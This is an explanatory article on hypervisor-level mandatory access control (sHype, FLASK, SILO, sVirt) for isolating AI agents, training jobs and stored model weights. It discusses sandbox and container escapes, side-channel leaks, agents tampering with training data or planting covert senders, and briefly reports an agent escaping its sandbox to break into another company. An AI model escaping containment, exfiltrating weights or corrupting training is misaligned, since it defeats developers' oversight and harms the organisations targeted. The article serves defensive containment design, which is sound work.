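# Hypervisor-enforced mandatory access control for isolating AI training and agent workloads

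## Virtual machines, mandatory rules and the untrusted guest

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which runs its own operating system as if on a separate computer. The hypervisor controls how much memory and processor time each virtual machine gets and which devices it can use. Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets permissions that the users and programs subject to it cannot change. In hypervisor-enforced mandatory access control, the hypervisor applies this policy to whole virtual machines, and the software inside them normally cannot tamper with the hypervisor.

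Both ideas are decades old and come from shared mainframes. AI developers have a new use for them because AI agents (programs in which a language model picks and runs its own commands) may run close to the machines that train models and store their weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

A *guest* is a virtual machine and everything running in it. The *host* is the physical computer and the software that runs on it outside the guests. Older papers use "virtual machine monitor" to mean the hypervisor, but today the term often means the host program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, that sets up one guest and imitates its devices.

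### How a hypervisor confines a guest

Processors run code at different levels of privilege. On Arm chips, according to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2019), applications run at the lowest level, the operating system's kernel (its core, which manages memory and devices) runs one level up, and the hypervisor runs above that. When a guest's kernel issues an instruction that would affect the whole machine, the processor can trap it, which means suspending the guest and handing control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor imitates the expected result for that guest alone and then resumes it. For example, an idle kernel normally puts the processor to sleep, but a hypervisor can trap that instruction and run another guest instead.

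Intel and AMD processors have a similar mechanism, in which traps are called exits. *Virtualization and Hardware-Based Security* (Perez, van Doorn and Sailer, 2008) describes one example. A guest kernel builds a page table, which translates the addresses programs use into physical memory addresses, and loads it into a special register, causing an exit. The hypervisor checks that every physical address in the table belongs to this guest, installs the table and lets the guest continue.

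Checking tables in software is slow and easy to get wrong, and newer processors make it unnecessary by adding a second level of page tables. The guest's kernel still keeps its own table, which translates a program's virtual address into what the kernel treats as a physical one. The hardware then translates that address into the real location using a second table, which only the hypervisor can write. If *g* is the guest's table and *h* is the hypervisor's, an access to address *v* reaches *h*(*g*(*v*)). An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can change *g*, but every access still stays within the range of *h*. Two guests share memory only if the hypervisor maps the same page for both. When the two tables set different permissions, the hardware applies the stricter ones, so the guest's kernel cannot make a page writable if the hypervisor has marked it read-only.

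Page tables restrict the processor's access to memory, but devices such as network cards and graphics processors can bypass them by reading and writing memory directly. Chandramouli (2018), in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a guest controlling such a device could use it to access memory belonging to another guest or to the hypervisor. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) can prevent this. It sits between devices and memory and gives each device its own translation table. If the hypervisor fills that table to match the guest's memory, the device can reach only the memory its guest can reach. The IOMMU must be enabled in the firmware, and NIST treats an unused one as a vulnerability in itself.

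### Why a container is a weaker boundary

Much of the software in data centres runs in containers, which look like virtual machines from the inside. A container is a set of processes that the host's kernel isolates from other processes. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, but all the containers on a computer depend on the same kernel, so a flaw in it can compromise the isolation of every container.

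The "Copy Fail" flaw of spring 2026, for example, let an ordinary user write to Linux's cached copy of any file that user could read. Linux keeps these copies of recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that the flaw affects almost every kernel released since 2017 and that attackers were already using it. It warns that they could break out of a container and reach other tenants on the host. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, who used AI-assisted analysis.

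In July 2026 Red Hat, a Linux vendor, tried the Copy Fail exploit on three copies of the same AI coding agent. One ran in a lightweight virtual machine, another ran in a container behind NVIDIA's OpenShell, and the third had both protections. OpenShell filters an agent's network and file access but relies on the shared kernel to do so. The exploit compromised the host from the copy that had only OpenShell, but failed against the two in virtual machines. The testers had first tried a command to post the agent's secrets to an outside server. OpenShell blocked that command, but the copy with only a virtual machine leaked its secrets.

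Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product in this test, and two attacks on three set-ups are more a demonstration than a measurement. Still, both results are what you would expect from how the mechanisms work. A separate kernel keeps corruption inside the virtual machine, but an outgoing web request is normal traffic and gets through unless someone adds a rule to block it.

The ranking is also less clear beyond plain containers. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, accepts that containers isolate less well than small virtual machines. It leaves open whether small virtual machines isolate better than Seatbelt, Apple's kernel-level policy sandbox, because the answer depends on the attacker being considered.

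### Mandatory rules and the reference monitor

Most everyday permissions are discretionary, meaning that the owner of a file decides who may read it. Programs act with their user's rights. In *The Inevitability of Failure*, written at the US National Security Agency (NSA), Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) point out that a flawed or malicious program can therefore change a discretionary policy without the user knowing. Only the policy's administrator can change a mandatory policy.

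NIST's glossary entry *mandatory access control (MAC)* requires more than central rules. A program with legitimate access to information must still be unable to pass it to unauthorised parties, grant its privileges to others, alter security attributes, choose the attributes of new objects or change the rules. An organisation may exempt particular trusted programs from some of these restrictions. Suppose an agent runs under an engineer's login and a malicious web page hijacks it. Discretionary permissions would let the agent open the engineer's dataset to everybody with one command. Mandatory access control blocks that command because the engineer never had the power to allow it.

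Something has to do the checking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, named that component the reference monitor. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and the threat that worried Anderson's panel was a user with a valid account who could write programs. A reference monitor compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the policy allows. Anderson set three requirements:

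- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson then applied this standard to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and people had already broken into it several times.

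A hypervisor comes closer to meeting the requirements of a reference monitor. In the model Perez and colleagues describe, guests request access to the machine's resources. Privilege levels protect the hypervisor from tampering, and the hardware prevents guests from bypassing it. The hypervisor can also be orders of magnitude smaller than a modern operating system, because it manages coarse objects such as disks and blocks of memory and leaves files and processes to the guests.

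Some hypervisors run within an ordinary operating system on the host, and NIST counts that whole operating system as trusted. It is therefore part of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the rules to hold. Even if the hypervisor is small, a large host kernel makes the trusted computing base large.

### Why the rules sit beneath the guest

Security software inside a guest depends on the guest's kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel can stop a virus scanner, feed false data to a logging tool or patch out a permission check. Anderson recognized in 1972 that a hostile user could modify the operating system to suspend its controls. Loscocco and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that applications cannot protect themselves on a weak operating system, and called for mandatory rules in the kernel.

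Sailer, Valdez and colleagues at IBM (2005) put mandatory access control in the hypervisor, beneath the guest's kernel, in a design called *sHype*. They found two faults in SELinux, which adds mandatory access control to the Linux kernel. Its policy had grown too complex for anyone to validate, and the system remained open to attack by its own most powerful user. With the check in the hypervisor, an attacker who completely takes over the guest still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the hardware or the policy to get past the check.

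NIST's trust model also treats everything in a virtual machine as untrusted, including its operating system, and treats the hardware and the part of the hypervisor that isolates guests from each other as trusted.

A hypervisor can allow or refuse a guest network access, but it cannot easily tell which program in the guest is requesting access, or for what purpose. Sailer and colleagues therefore leave finer decisions to the guest's own operating system. In the Red Hat test, too, a filter above the kernel caught the leak. Controls inside a guest are worth having as long as nothing vital depends on them alone.

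### Agents, training jobs and stored weights

The cause of an agent's misbehaviour hardly matters for threat modelling. Prasakis assumes an adversary with full privileges inside its sandbox, whether the cause is a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) or the model's own error. This harsh assumption suits a hypervisor, which can observe only what a guest tries to do.

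Guests in which agents run code are the most exposed. A coding agent reads strangers' contributions and installs packages from the internet as part of its normal work, so Red Hat compares its needs to those of a workload that an attacker has already compromised. A hijacked agent could leak source code and passwords, try kernel exploits on its host, or attack other organisations, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026 when it escaped its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 agent users had a sandbox, though the respondents came largely from Prasakis's own circles.

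A training job holds the training data, the code that scores the model, and checkpoints, which are periodic saves of the weights. If an agent assigned to fix a stalled run misbehaved, it could copy the data. It could also change examples or scoring code so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. That damage would outlast the guest, because later checkpoints would carry it forward. A rule can limit where the job writes weights but cannot forbid writing them, because that is the job's purpose.

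Few programs need to read the whole file of stored weights, so access to it should be controlled more tightly. Stealing the weights requires both read access and a way to send them out, so a policy can deny an agent's guest access to the disk that holds them, or deny network access to any guest that has the disk. Write access creates a separate risk that someone will replace the model with an altered one.

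Sharing a host adds risks for all of these workloads. According to NIST, a rogue guest might break into other guests' memory or storage, fake a network address to intercept their traffic, or use so much of the machine that the other guests stall.

### From isolation to governed sharing

Isolating guests from one another solves part of this problem. In *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, Karger (2005) describes hypervisors that provide only isolation, and doubts that many people want one. They save buying several machines when the alternative is an expensive mainframe, but on cheap hardware separate computers give the same result. Users also soon grow frustrated when they cannot move information between guests. AI workloads would quickly run into the same problem, because training jobs need data, checkpoints have to reach storage, and agents need a model to call. Each of these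 connections is an exception to isolation, and mandatory access control determines which exceptions are allowed.

Sailer and colleagues describe a computer with four guests, two running company servers on one virtual network and two running development systems on another. A virus in one development guest can infect the other through their network or a shared disk, but it cannot reach the servers because the two pairs share no resources. Information can also pass between guests that never share a resource at the same time, if one writes to a virtual disk that an administrator later attaches to another. A policy must therefore control both simultaneous sharing and the reassignment of resources from one guest to another.

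IBM built the first virtual machine systems in the mid-1960s, and by 1972 Anderson was proposing a security kernel beneath virtual machines, with IBM's VM/370 as a model. KVM/370, a hardened version of VM/370 unrelated to Linux's KVM, implemented the idea, as did Digital's secure virtual machine monitor for its VAX computers. Both labelled guests and used a policy to control what they shared. Neither reached a wide market, and Perez and colleagues tentatively attribute this to their military design goals and a lack of commercial demand. The NSA's NetTop had the more modest purpose of reducing the number of computers on an analyst's desk. It connected separate guests to separate networks and let them share nothing. Because it ran on SELinux, Karger disputed the agency's description of it as high-assurance. In 2005, IBM's sHype brought back labels to decide what guests could share. It was designed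 for medium assurance, which an existing commercial hypervisor could reach.

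## How labels decide what a virtual machine may share

The first version of sHype ran on an IBM research hypervisor. It added about 1,000 lines of code and, as Sailer and colleagues reported, controlled only virtual networks. Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues (2005), in *Building a MAC-based Security Architecture for the Xen Opensource Hypervisor*, describe how the team then moved the design to Xen, an open-source hypervisor. Xen suits this kind of control because its guests have only two ways to reach each other:

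- An *event channel* carries signals between two guests, like a doorbell.
- A *grant* lets one guest open some of its own memory pages to another.

All other sharing between guests depends on these two mechanisms. To read a virtual disk, for example, a guest puts a request in shared memory and signals the guest that owns the physical disk. A hypervisor that checks event channels and grants therefore also controls which guests can connect to a virtual disk, network card or terminal.

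Xen starts one privileged guest, called Domain 0, before all others. Domain 0 creates, saves, moves and destroys the other guests, and assigns devices to them.

### Types, labels and a small cluster

In an sHype policy, each *type* names a workload, and a guest's label is its set of types. Guests with a type in common may share resources. According to the Xen Project manual (2006), a guest's rights depend only on its label, not on its name or number. Each guest has exactly one label, because two labels could lead to conflicting decisions on the same request.

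Consider five guests in a small AI cluster, all running on one host for now:

| Guest | Purpose | Types in its label |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Keeps the model weights | {weights} |
| Train | Runs the training job and saves checkpoints to Store | {weights} |
| Agent-1 | Runs an AI agent's code for one evaluation | {eval-1} |
| Agent-2 | Runs another agent's code for a separate evaluation | {eval-2} |
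| Mirror | Serves software packages to both agents | {eval-1, eval-2} |

An administrator writes these sets in an XML file. *sHype/ACM User Guide Chapter* (Sailer, 2006) gives a complete 90-line example for two rival soft-drink companies. After a header with the policy's name, the file lists the types, the conflict sets (types that may not run on the same host at once) and the label definitions. It contains no access rules, because the only rule the policy needs is built into the hypervisor. Domain 0 gets a label with every type so that it can connect to every guest.

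A tool then translates the file into a compact binary table, which the boot loader loads along with the hypervisor, so the hypervisor never has to parse XML. The graphical policy editor can run on any untrusted machine. The translation tool is part of the trusted computing base, since anyone who controls it controls the policy.

In Sailer's guide, Xen will not start a guest that has no label. After the administrator labels the guest, Xen still will not start it, because its disk image and swap file have no labels. Guests barred from communicating could otherwise pass data through an unlabelled disk. The guest starts once both files carry its type, but not after the administrator relabels the swap file with another company's type.

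### One rule, ten pairs

This rule is called *simple type enforcement*. Write *T*(*a*) for the set of types in guest *a*'s label. Guests *a* and *b* may communicate if and only if their sets overlap:

*T*(*a*) ∩ *T*(*b*) ≠ ∅

A resource such as a virtual disk has a single type. A guest may use the resource if and only if that type is in the guest's set of types.

The five guests in the cluster form ten pairs:

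| Pair | Types in common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store and Train | weights | permitted |
| Store and Agent-1 | none | denied |
| Store and Agent-2 | none | denied |
| Store and Mirror | none | denied |
| Train and Agent-1 | none | denied |
| Train and Agent-2 | none | denied |
| Train and Mirror | none | denied |
| Agent-1 and Agent-2 | none | denied |
| Agent-1 and Mirror | eval-1 | permitted |
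| Agent-2 and Mirror | eval-2 | permitted |

The rule does not distinguish reading from writing, so if Train may fetch weights from Store, the hypervisor will also let it send altered weights back. An administrator cannot use types to let Train read a finished model but not replace it, so Store's own software has to refuse the write.

Permission is also not transitive. Agent-1 and Agent-2 are not allowed to communicate with each other, but both are allowed to communicate with Mirror, which could pass data between them.

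Store and Mirror are both servers, but Mirror needs far more trust. Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues (2005) explain why in *Building a General-Purpose Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*. If everything a server holds has the same label, any client allowed to connect may have any of it. A server with several labels, such as Mirror, has to keep its clients' data apart. If an attacker takes over Store, the hypervisor still confines the weights to Store and Train, but if an attacker takes over Mirror, the separation between the two evaluations is lost. For this reason, Sailer's guide advises giving ordinary guests only one type.

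A server like Mirror can query the hypervisor for a connected guest's types, and the hypervisor returns only those that Mirror also holds. For Agent-1, it returns {eval-1}, so Mirror's software can offer that agent the eval-1 files and no others. Mirror does not have to rely on what Agent-1 reports about itself, but its software must still apply the hypervisor's result correctly.

### From request to decision

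Suppose Agent-1 needs a package from Mirror. Its kernel asks the hypervisor for an event channel to Mirror, and four steps follow:

1. A *hook*, a short piece of code that IBM inserted into Xen's event-channel code, looks up the labels of both guests in the hypervisor's own memory.
2. The hook passes them to the access control module, the part of the hypervisor that holds the policy.
3. The module compares the two sets, which it stores as rows of bits with one bit per type. In the order weights, eval-1, eval-2, Agent-1 is 010 and Mirror is 011. A bitwise AND gives 010, and any 1 in the result means a shared type.
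4. The module returns its decision, and the hook lets Xen set up the channel.

If Agent-1 had requested a channel to Store, the module would have computed 010 AND 100 = 000, and the request would have failed with an error.

Another hook does the same for grants. A third covers operations on whole guests, such as creating, saving or migrating one. It attaches the label when a guest starts, and the module also checks the conflict sets at that point.

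These hooks run when guests set up a connection, not each time they use it, mainly for performance reasons. Notes from a February 2005 meeting of the Xen Project (2005) record general agreement that mandatory access control must not slow Xen down. Checking every message would also be pointless under this rule, because the same two labels always produce the same decision. For shared memory, the hardware's page tables still limit each access to the pages in the grant. But the hypervisor never examines what the guests send, so once Agent-1 has its connection to Mirror, it can send a package request, an exploit or a stolen file.

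Even checks at set-up can become frequent, because a guest may create new grants while it sends network packets or reads a disk. sHype therefore caches its decisions. In one layout the team tried, each guest's record in the hypervisor holds one bit for every other guest. A 1 means the module has already permitted the pair, and a 0 means the hook must call the module. One bit covers both event channels and grants because the rule treats them alike. The cache stores only permissions, so a guest that keeps trying forbidden connections triggers a full check every time.

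The cache creates a risk because Xen identifies guests by number and may reuse the number of a guest that has gone. Suppose Mirror shuts down and a new guest labeled {weights} receives its number. If Mirror's old bits were still set, both agents could connect to the new guest without a check. The hypervisor must therefore clear a departing guest's bits from every other guest's record.

### Changing the policy while guests run

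Checking only at set-up causes a problem when the policy changes. Suppose an administrator removes eval-2 from Mirror's label while Agent-2 is connected to Mirror. New requests from Agent-2 should fail, but the cached bit still permits them and the existing connection stays open.

sHype deals with both. It updates the cached decisions, then runs a re-evaluation function that repeats the original check for each open event channel and grant and revokes any that the new policy forbids. A guest that tries to use a revoked event channel gets an error code, which its software has to be able to handle anyway. Revoking shared memory is rougher. A device driver inside the guest may try to write a request to a page that it can no longer reach, which causes a memory fault. In 2005 the team was still working on a way to warn guests first, so that they could fail more gracefully.

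Revocation only affects future access. If Agent-2 has already copied files from Mirror, changing the label does not take them back.

### How much code, and how much delay

The June 2005 draft puts the Xen version at about 2,000 lines in its introduction and 2,600 in its evaluation. Very little of this changed existing code. In the Xen Project's record of the change (2005), the file for simple type enforcement has 638 lines and the one for conflict sets has 503, while the existing event-channel file changed by 4 lines and the grant file by 6. A reviewer can therefore find every place where the policy applies without reading all of Xen, which matters because people must be able to analyse a reference monitor.

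The draft also claims near-zero overhead on speed-critical operations, but it contains no measurements, only a note promising reviewers a table of benchmarks. The claim is based on the design. Setting up event channels and starting guests are rarely urgent, and the cache handles most grant requests. This is a good reason to expect low overhead, but operators can't use it to work out how much delay to plan for.

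Mandatory controls in earlier hypervisors slowed them down and required extensive rewriting. Sailer and colleagues cite Karger's figures for KVM/370, which ran at 10 to 50% of normal performance and required its developers to rewrite half of the hypervisor. Digital's VAX monitor ran at 30 to 90% and required a complete rewrite. sHype needs less rewriting and slows the system less, largely because it doesn't try to close covert channels, as both earlier projects did.

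Early sHype also had a large gap because it did not yet control traffic through Domain 0's virtual network. Sailer's 2006 guide proposes a test in which two guests with different types try and fail to contact each other over the network, but then notes that they can still communicate through Domain 0. In the example cluster, Agent-1 and Train could each have a virtual network card connected to Domain 0. The hypervisor would allow both connections because Domain 0 has every type, and Domain 0 would then forward packets between the two guests. The seven denials in the table would therefore hold only for direct channels. Administrators had to close the gap with hand-written filters in Domain 0, an approach that does not scale well, according to the guide.

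### Finer rules: Xen Security Modules and FLASK

Xen now has a general framework for such policies, called Xen Security Modules (XSM). As in sHype, hooks in the hypervisor call a separate module for each decision, and the operator chooses the module. The most detailed module is FLASK, which brings SELinux-style policies to Xen and uses the same label format and policy compiler as SELinux. FLASK has to run in the hypervisor because, according to a Packt handbook on SELinux, SELinux inside a Xen guest cannot see the other guests.

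sHype asks only whether two labels share a type. A FLASK rule names the type making the request, the type it wants to act on and the exact operation. A patch by De Graaf (2013) that documents FLASK's permissions shows how specific these are: setting the machine's clock, reading its console, clearing the console and updating the processor's microcode each have their own. FLASK also has separate permissions for mapping another guest's memory read-only and mapping it writable. An administrator could therefore let Train read pages that Store shares but not change them, which simple type enforcement cannot express.

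A guest under FLASK has one type rather than a set, so the overlap rule does not apply. To reproduce the example cluster, an administrator could give Store, Train, Mirror and each of the two agents its own type, then write rules for the three permitted pairs. This takes more work, but it lets the administrator give the two sides of a connection different rights.

In the example policy in the Xen Project's *XSM/FLASK Configuration*, guests of the standard type may all communicate with each other, while guests of an isolated type may communicate only with Domain 0. Another type prevents Domain 0 from reading a guest's memory once it has created the guest. That would be useful for Store, but sHype has no equivalent because its Domain 0 holds every type.

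A guest must be able to map its own memory, but a rule that lets guests of one type map memory of that type would also let them map each other's memory. FLASK avoids this by giving a guest a second type that applies only when it acts on itself.

All this detail makes a policy hard to write correctly. The documentation recommends starting in *permissive* mode, in which Xen logs forbidden operations but allows them. An existing SELinux tool can turn the logged denials into new rules that permit those operations, and the documentation advises reviewing the rules by hand. This review is essential with AI agents, because if an agent probes its surroundings during the trial period, the log will contain its probes alongside the legitimate requests, and the tool will generate rules that allow both.

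Xen also includes a much simpler module called SILO, which lets guests communicate with Domain 0 but not with each other. It would deny all ten pairs in the example cluster, including Store and Train, so any exchange between guests would have to go through Domain 0.

### sVirt: labels in the host's kernel

Unlike Xen, KVM turns the Linux kernel itself into a hypervisor, and each guest runs as part of an ordinary Linux process, usually QEMU. SELinux on the host can therefore label guests just as it labels any other process. James Morris announced a project to do this, called sVirt, in 2008, according to OpenXT's *SELinux sVirt*. sVirt became part of libvirt, the standard software for managing virtual machines on Linux.

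By default, libvirt picks the labels. In an example from Red Hat's *sVirt Labeling*, libvirt gives one QEMU process the category pair c87,c520 and puts the same pair on that guest's disk image. Another guest gets a different pair. All the processes have the same SELinux type, `svirt_t`, so the categories separate one guest from another.

These labels matter most after a partial escape. A guest's programs cannot normally open files on the host, but QEMU can. Suppose Agent-1's code exploits a bug in QEMU's emulated network card and takes over the process. Without sVirt, the hijacked process could open any disk image that QEMU's user account can reach, but with sVirt the host's kernel blocks access to Train's image because the categories do not match. As with a container, an exploit against the host's kernel would defeat this protection.

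sVirt's default labels keep guests apart and do not describe groups that may share. They also cover processes and files, not the packets that guests send each other over the host's virtual network. To reproduce the example cluster, an administrator would need to choose labels by hand and add firewall rules.

### What is maintained in 2026

Xen is in active development. The Linux Foundation's *Xen Project Releases Xen 4.22* (2026) announced the latest version on July 30, 2026, and the project promises five years of security support for it. The label-based modules have weaker support. The Xen Project's *Support statement for this release*, written for the 4.21 development branch, lists the XSM framework and SILO as supported but FLASK and its default policy as experimental. sHype's module is no longer among the options.

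| Mechanism | What enforces it | What it checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| sHype | Xen hypervisor, with Domain 0's help for disks | Do the labels share a type? | No longer listed by Xen |
| FLASK | Xen hypervisor | Does a rule allow this operation between these types? | Experimental, off by default |
| SILO | Xen hypervisor | Is one of the two guests Domain 0? | Supported |
| sVirt | SELinux in the host's Linux kernel | Does the process hold the file's categories? | In current SELinux policy |

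In a July 2024 discussion, developers at the Xen Project (2024) noted that SILO is the only configuration with security support on Arm processors. ManKier's current manual page *svirt_selinux* still documents the sVirt policy and its categories.

At the February 2005 meeting, Leendert van Doorn of IBM argued that security in Xen should always be on. But users of sHype in 2006 had to change a build setting and recompile Xen, and users of FLASK still have to. Operators who want supported software today can get strict separation from SILO or sVirt. Controlled sharing enforced by the hypervisor, which was the purpose of sHype, requires a module that Xen's developers call experimental.

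### Who assigns labels, and what a mistake costs

A hypervisor compares labels that somebody else assigned, and it cannot check whether a guest contains weights or an agent. In sHype, an administrator defines the labels and software in Domain 0 attaches them to guests and disks. In FLASK, a line in the guest's configuration sets the label. In sVirt, libvirt normally chooses the label. Administrators can set fixed labels instead, but then they must label the disk images correctly themselves, because sVirt never relabels those images.

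Forgetting a label blocks access in sHype but can allow it in SELinux. In sHype, an unlabelled disk shares no type with anything, so no guest can use it and somebody soon notices the mistake. SELinux's category check lets a process write to a file if the process holds all the file's categories, so every process passes the check when the file has none. Red Hat documents that every guest's process can write to an image with the label `svirt_image_t:s0`, which has no categories. If an administrator gave Store's image that label by mistake, everything would appear to work, but an agent that had taken over its QEMU process could overwrite the weights.

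Labels can also be lost or applied to the wrong resource. sHype on Xen recorded each disk image's label in a file that listed images by their location. An image lost its label if someone moved it, and a different image saved at the old location would have received that label. FLASK has a similar weakness with physical devices. Administrators can label a device with a command in Domain 0, but must run it again after every restart and every policy reload. They can write device labels into the policy instead, but then the policy fits only one machine, and a new expansion card may prevent that machine from starting.

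The most dangerous mistakes are labels that are valid but too broad. The policy tools check the structure of the XML file, but not whether the labels match what the administrator intended. Suppose Train also needs software packages, and an administrator adds weights to Mirror's label so that the two can connect. Mirror's set becomes {weights, eval-1, eval-2}, which overlaps with every other guest's. Five of the ten pairs are now permitted instead of three, and one of the new pairs connects Mirror to Store. Agents that run untrusted code could then reach the weights by compromising Mirror. The agents' own labels haven't changed, so a reviewer who checked only those would miss the problem.

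Adding a new type, packages, to Train and Mirror would do less damage. The only new connection would be between those two guests, and Mirror still could not reach Store. But the agents could still attack Train through Mirror, and Train can reach Store. Running a second mirror with the label {packages} and adding that type only to Train would be safer. The second mirror could then reach Train but not Store, and neither agent could reach the second mirror. This requires one more guest, and the administrator must trust Train, which now has two types, not to pass weights to the new mirror.

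## Rules on which virtual machines may run on the same computer

Labels control what guests may share on request, but they don't affect the caches and other hardware that all guests on a host use. One guest can learn about another through this shared hardware, so sHype has a separate rule that decides which guests may run on the same host at the same time. IBM adapted the rule from a policy for financial analysts.

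### The Chinese Wall policy

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalizes the code of practice that an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its rival. The policy groups files into datasets, one for each client company, and groups the datasets of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A user may open a file if they have already opened one from the same dataset, or if they have not yet opened any file in that conflict-of-interest class.

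Suppose a system holds data on Bank-A, Oil-A and Oil-B. A new analyst may open any of the three. Once the analyst opens one oil company's data, the system blocks access to the other's but still allows access to Bank-A. The system therefore has to record what each user has read. The best-known military policy did not need this record, because it compared a user's clearance with the file's classification.

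Rules that restrict only reading do not stop information from passing between competitors. If one analyst can read Oil-A and Bank-A, and another can read Oil-B and Bank-A, the first could copy Oil-A's plans into a Bank-A file for the second to read. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's dataset only if they cannot read confidential data about any other company.

### From what a user has read to what is running now

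sHype applies the idea to hosts instead of people. The example policy that Sailer (2005), in *shype4xen_readme.txt*, describes has two conflict sets, {t2, t3} and {t0, t5, t6}. A host may run guests of type t2 or guests of type t3, but not both at once. It may also run guests of one type from the other set.

Each guest has a set of types for this rule, separate from the set that decides what it may share. Write *P*(*g*) for the placement types of guest *g*, and *R* for the placement types of all guests now running on the host. Guest *g* may start if and only if, for every conflict set *C*,

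|*C* ∩ (*R* ∪ *P*(*g*))| ≤ 1

At most one type from each conflict set may be running on the host once a guest has started. According to Sailer and colleagues, the hypervisor checks this again when a saved guest resumes and when a guest arrives from another host.

For example, suppose the conflict set is {weights, agent} and a host is running Train, so *R* = {weights}. The hypervisor blocks Agent-1, whose placement type is agent, because the host would then be running both types in the set. Store can start because its type, weights, is already running.

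Sailer's (2005) code for Xen counts the running guests of each type, so no agent can start on the host until both Store and Train have stopped. It records a new guest's conflicts before the guest finishes starting, so the check also covers another guest starting at the same time. Because the code compares a new guest only with those already running, a label containing two conflicting types would pass on an empty host. sHype's policy rules therefore forbid such labels.

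If an administrator tries to load new conflict sets that the running guests already violate, the load fails with an error and the old policy stays in force. To enforce the new sets, the hypervisor would have to stop or move a guest, whereas type enforcement can just revoke a forbidden connection.

Under Brewer and Nash's policy, an analyst who has read Oil-A's files can never get access to Oil-B's. sHype changes this rule so that hosts can be reused, and a host that has finished running Train can then run an agent. This is safe only if nothing of Train remains on the host. *Managing the Risk of Covert Information Flows in Virtual Machine Systems* (Jaeger, Sailer and Sreenivasan, 2007) states that sHype assumes guests can leak to each other only while they run at the same time, and that the host erases everything a guest leaves behind. If a host gave Train's old memory pages or swap file to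 Agent-1 without erasing them, the agent could read weights without breaking the placement rule. sHype also drops Brewer and Nash's restriction on writing and relies on type enforcement to stop one guest from copying data to another.

### What guests on one host share

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that respond much faster than main memory. A guest that times its own memory accesses can detect when another guest has pushed its data out of a cache, and can infer something about what the other guest was doing. This is called a side channel, and it becomes a covert channel if the other guest cooperates, for example by filling the cache to send a 1 and leaving it alone to send a 0.

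Branch predictors are another shared part. They predict what a program will do next so that the processor can work ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but the discarded work can leave traces in a cache, including traces of data that the program was not allowed to read. sHype's hooks cannot block any of this because they run only when a guest makes a request to the hypervisor.

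In their first sHype report, Sailer and colleagues distinguished covert channels that use storage from those that use timing. One guest might signal another by filling a shared disk, which limits on disk use can usually prevent. Timing channels are much harder to close, because the standard remedy slows every operation to the speed of the slowest. They judged that moving the guests to separate machines is almost always cheaper. They recommended separate hardware wherever isolation must be absolute, and described conflict sets as a way to approximate it.

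### Leaks measured in 2025 and 2026

*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2026) showed that such attacks can work on busy commercial machines, which some cloud providers and kernel developers had doubted. The researchers rented ordinary virtual machines on Google's cloud and read the private key of a web server in another guest. This took 15 hours on average while other work was running on the host, and they had no inside knowledge of the host. The attack combined two long-known weaknesses considered harmless or fixed, one of them a flaw in older Intel processors discovered in 2018. Neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected it. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, and both companies have since installed a patch.

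The defences in place were a kind of placement rule. The host cleared a core's fastest cache before running a guest, and *core scheduling* allowed only guests that trusted each other to use the same core at the same time. Together these measures stop one guest from reading another's data directly, but they leave the host's data exposed, and Hertogh and colleagues reached the other guest's data through the host. On Amazon's cloud they got only harmless host data, because the hypervisor there keeps guests' sensitive data out of its own address space.

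Stronger defences exist, but they reduce performance more. A host can turn off hardware threading so that each core runs only one program at a time, but Hertogh and colleagues describe the loss of performance as significant. Complete protection on the affected processors would require turning off the second level of page tables, and providers consider that loss of performance too great. Newer processors have a fix in the hardware. A conflict set works whatever the flaw is, because a guest on another host has no data in this host's memory or caches to steal.

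VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, exploits the processor's branch predictor. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives On CPUs* (2025), it let a guest on an AMD Zen 4 processor read the memory of its QEMU process on the host at 32 bytes per second. SecurityWeek reports that finding and reading a disk-encryption key took about 18 minutes. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's whole Zen series and several Intel generations as affected. The fix is to clear the predictor before QEMU runs, with a typical slowdown of about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*.

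Conflict sets would not have stopped VMScape, because a guest always shares a host with its own QEMU process. Operators can limit the damage by keeping valuable keys out of that process.

At 32 bytes per second, copying a 100-gigabyte file of weights would take about a century. A leak this slow could still expose small secrets, which might include the key that decrypts the stored weights or a password for the machine that holds them. Cooperating guests may leak data faster, because the sender can deliberately produce a clear signal. An agent with access to a training job could plant such a sender.

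An attacker also has to get onto the victim's host. In *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) developed techniques for this and for coping with noise, then leaked information between customers of Google Cloud Run, a public service. A customer can avoid sharing a host with strangers by renting the whole host, as Hertogh and colleagues did so that their experiments could not expose anyone else's data. But an AI developer that does this could still end up with its agents on the same host as its weights, because the provider separates customers from each other but doesn't separate one customer's workloads.

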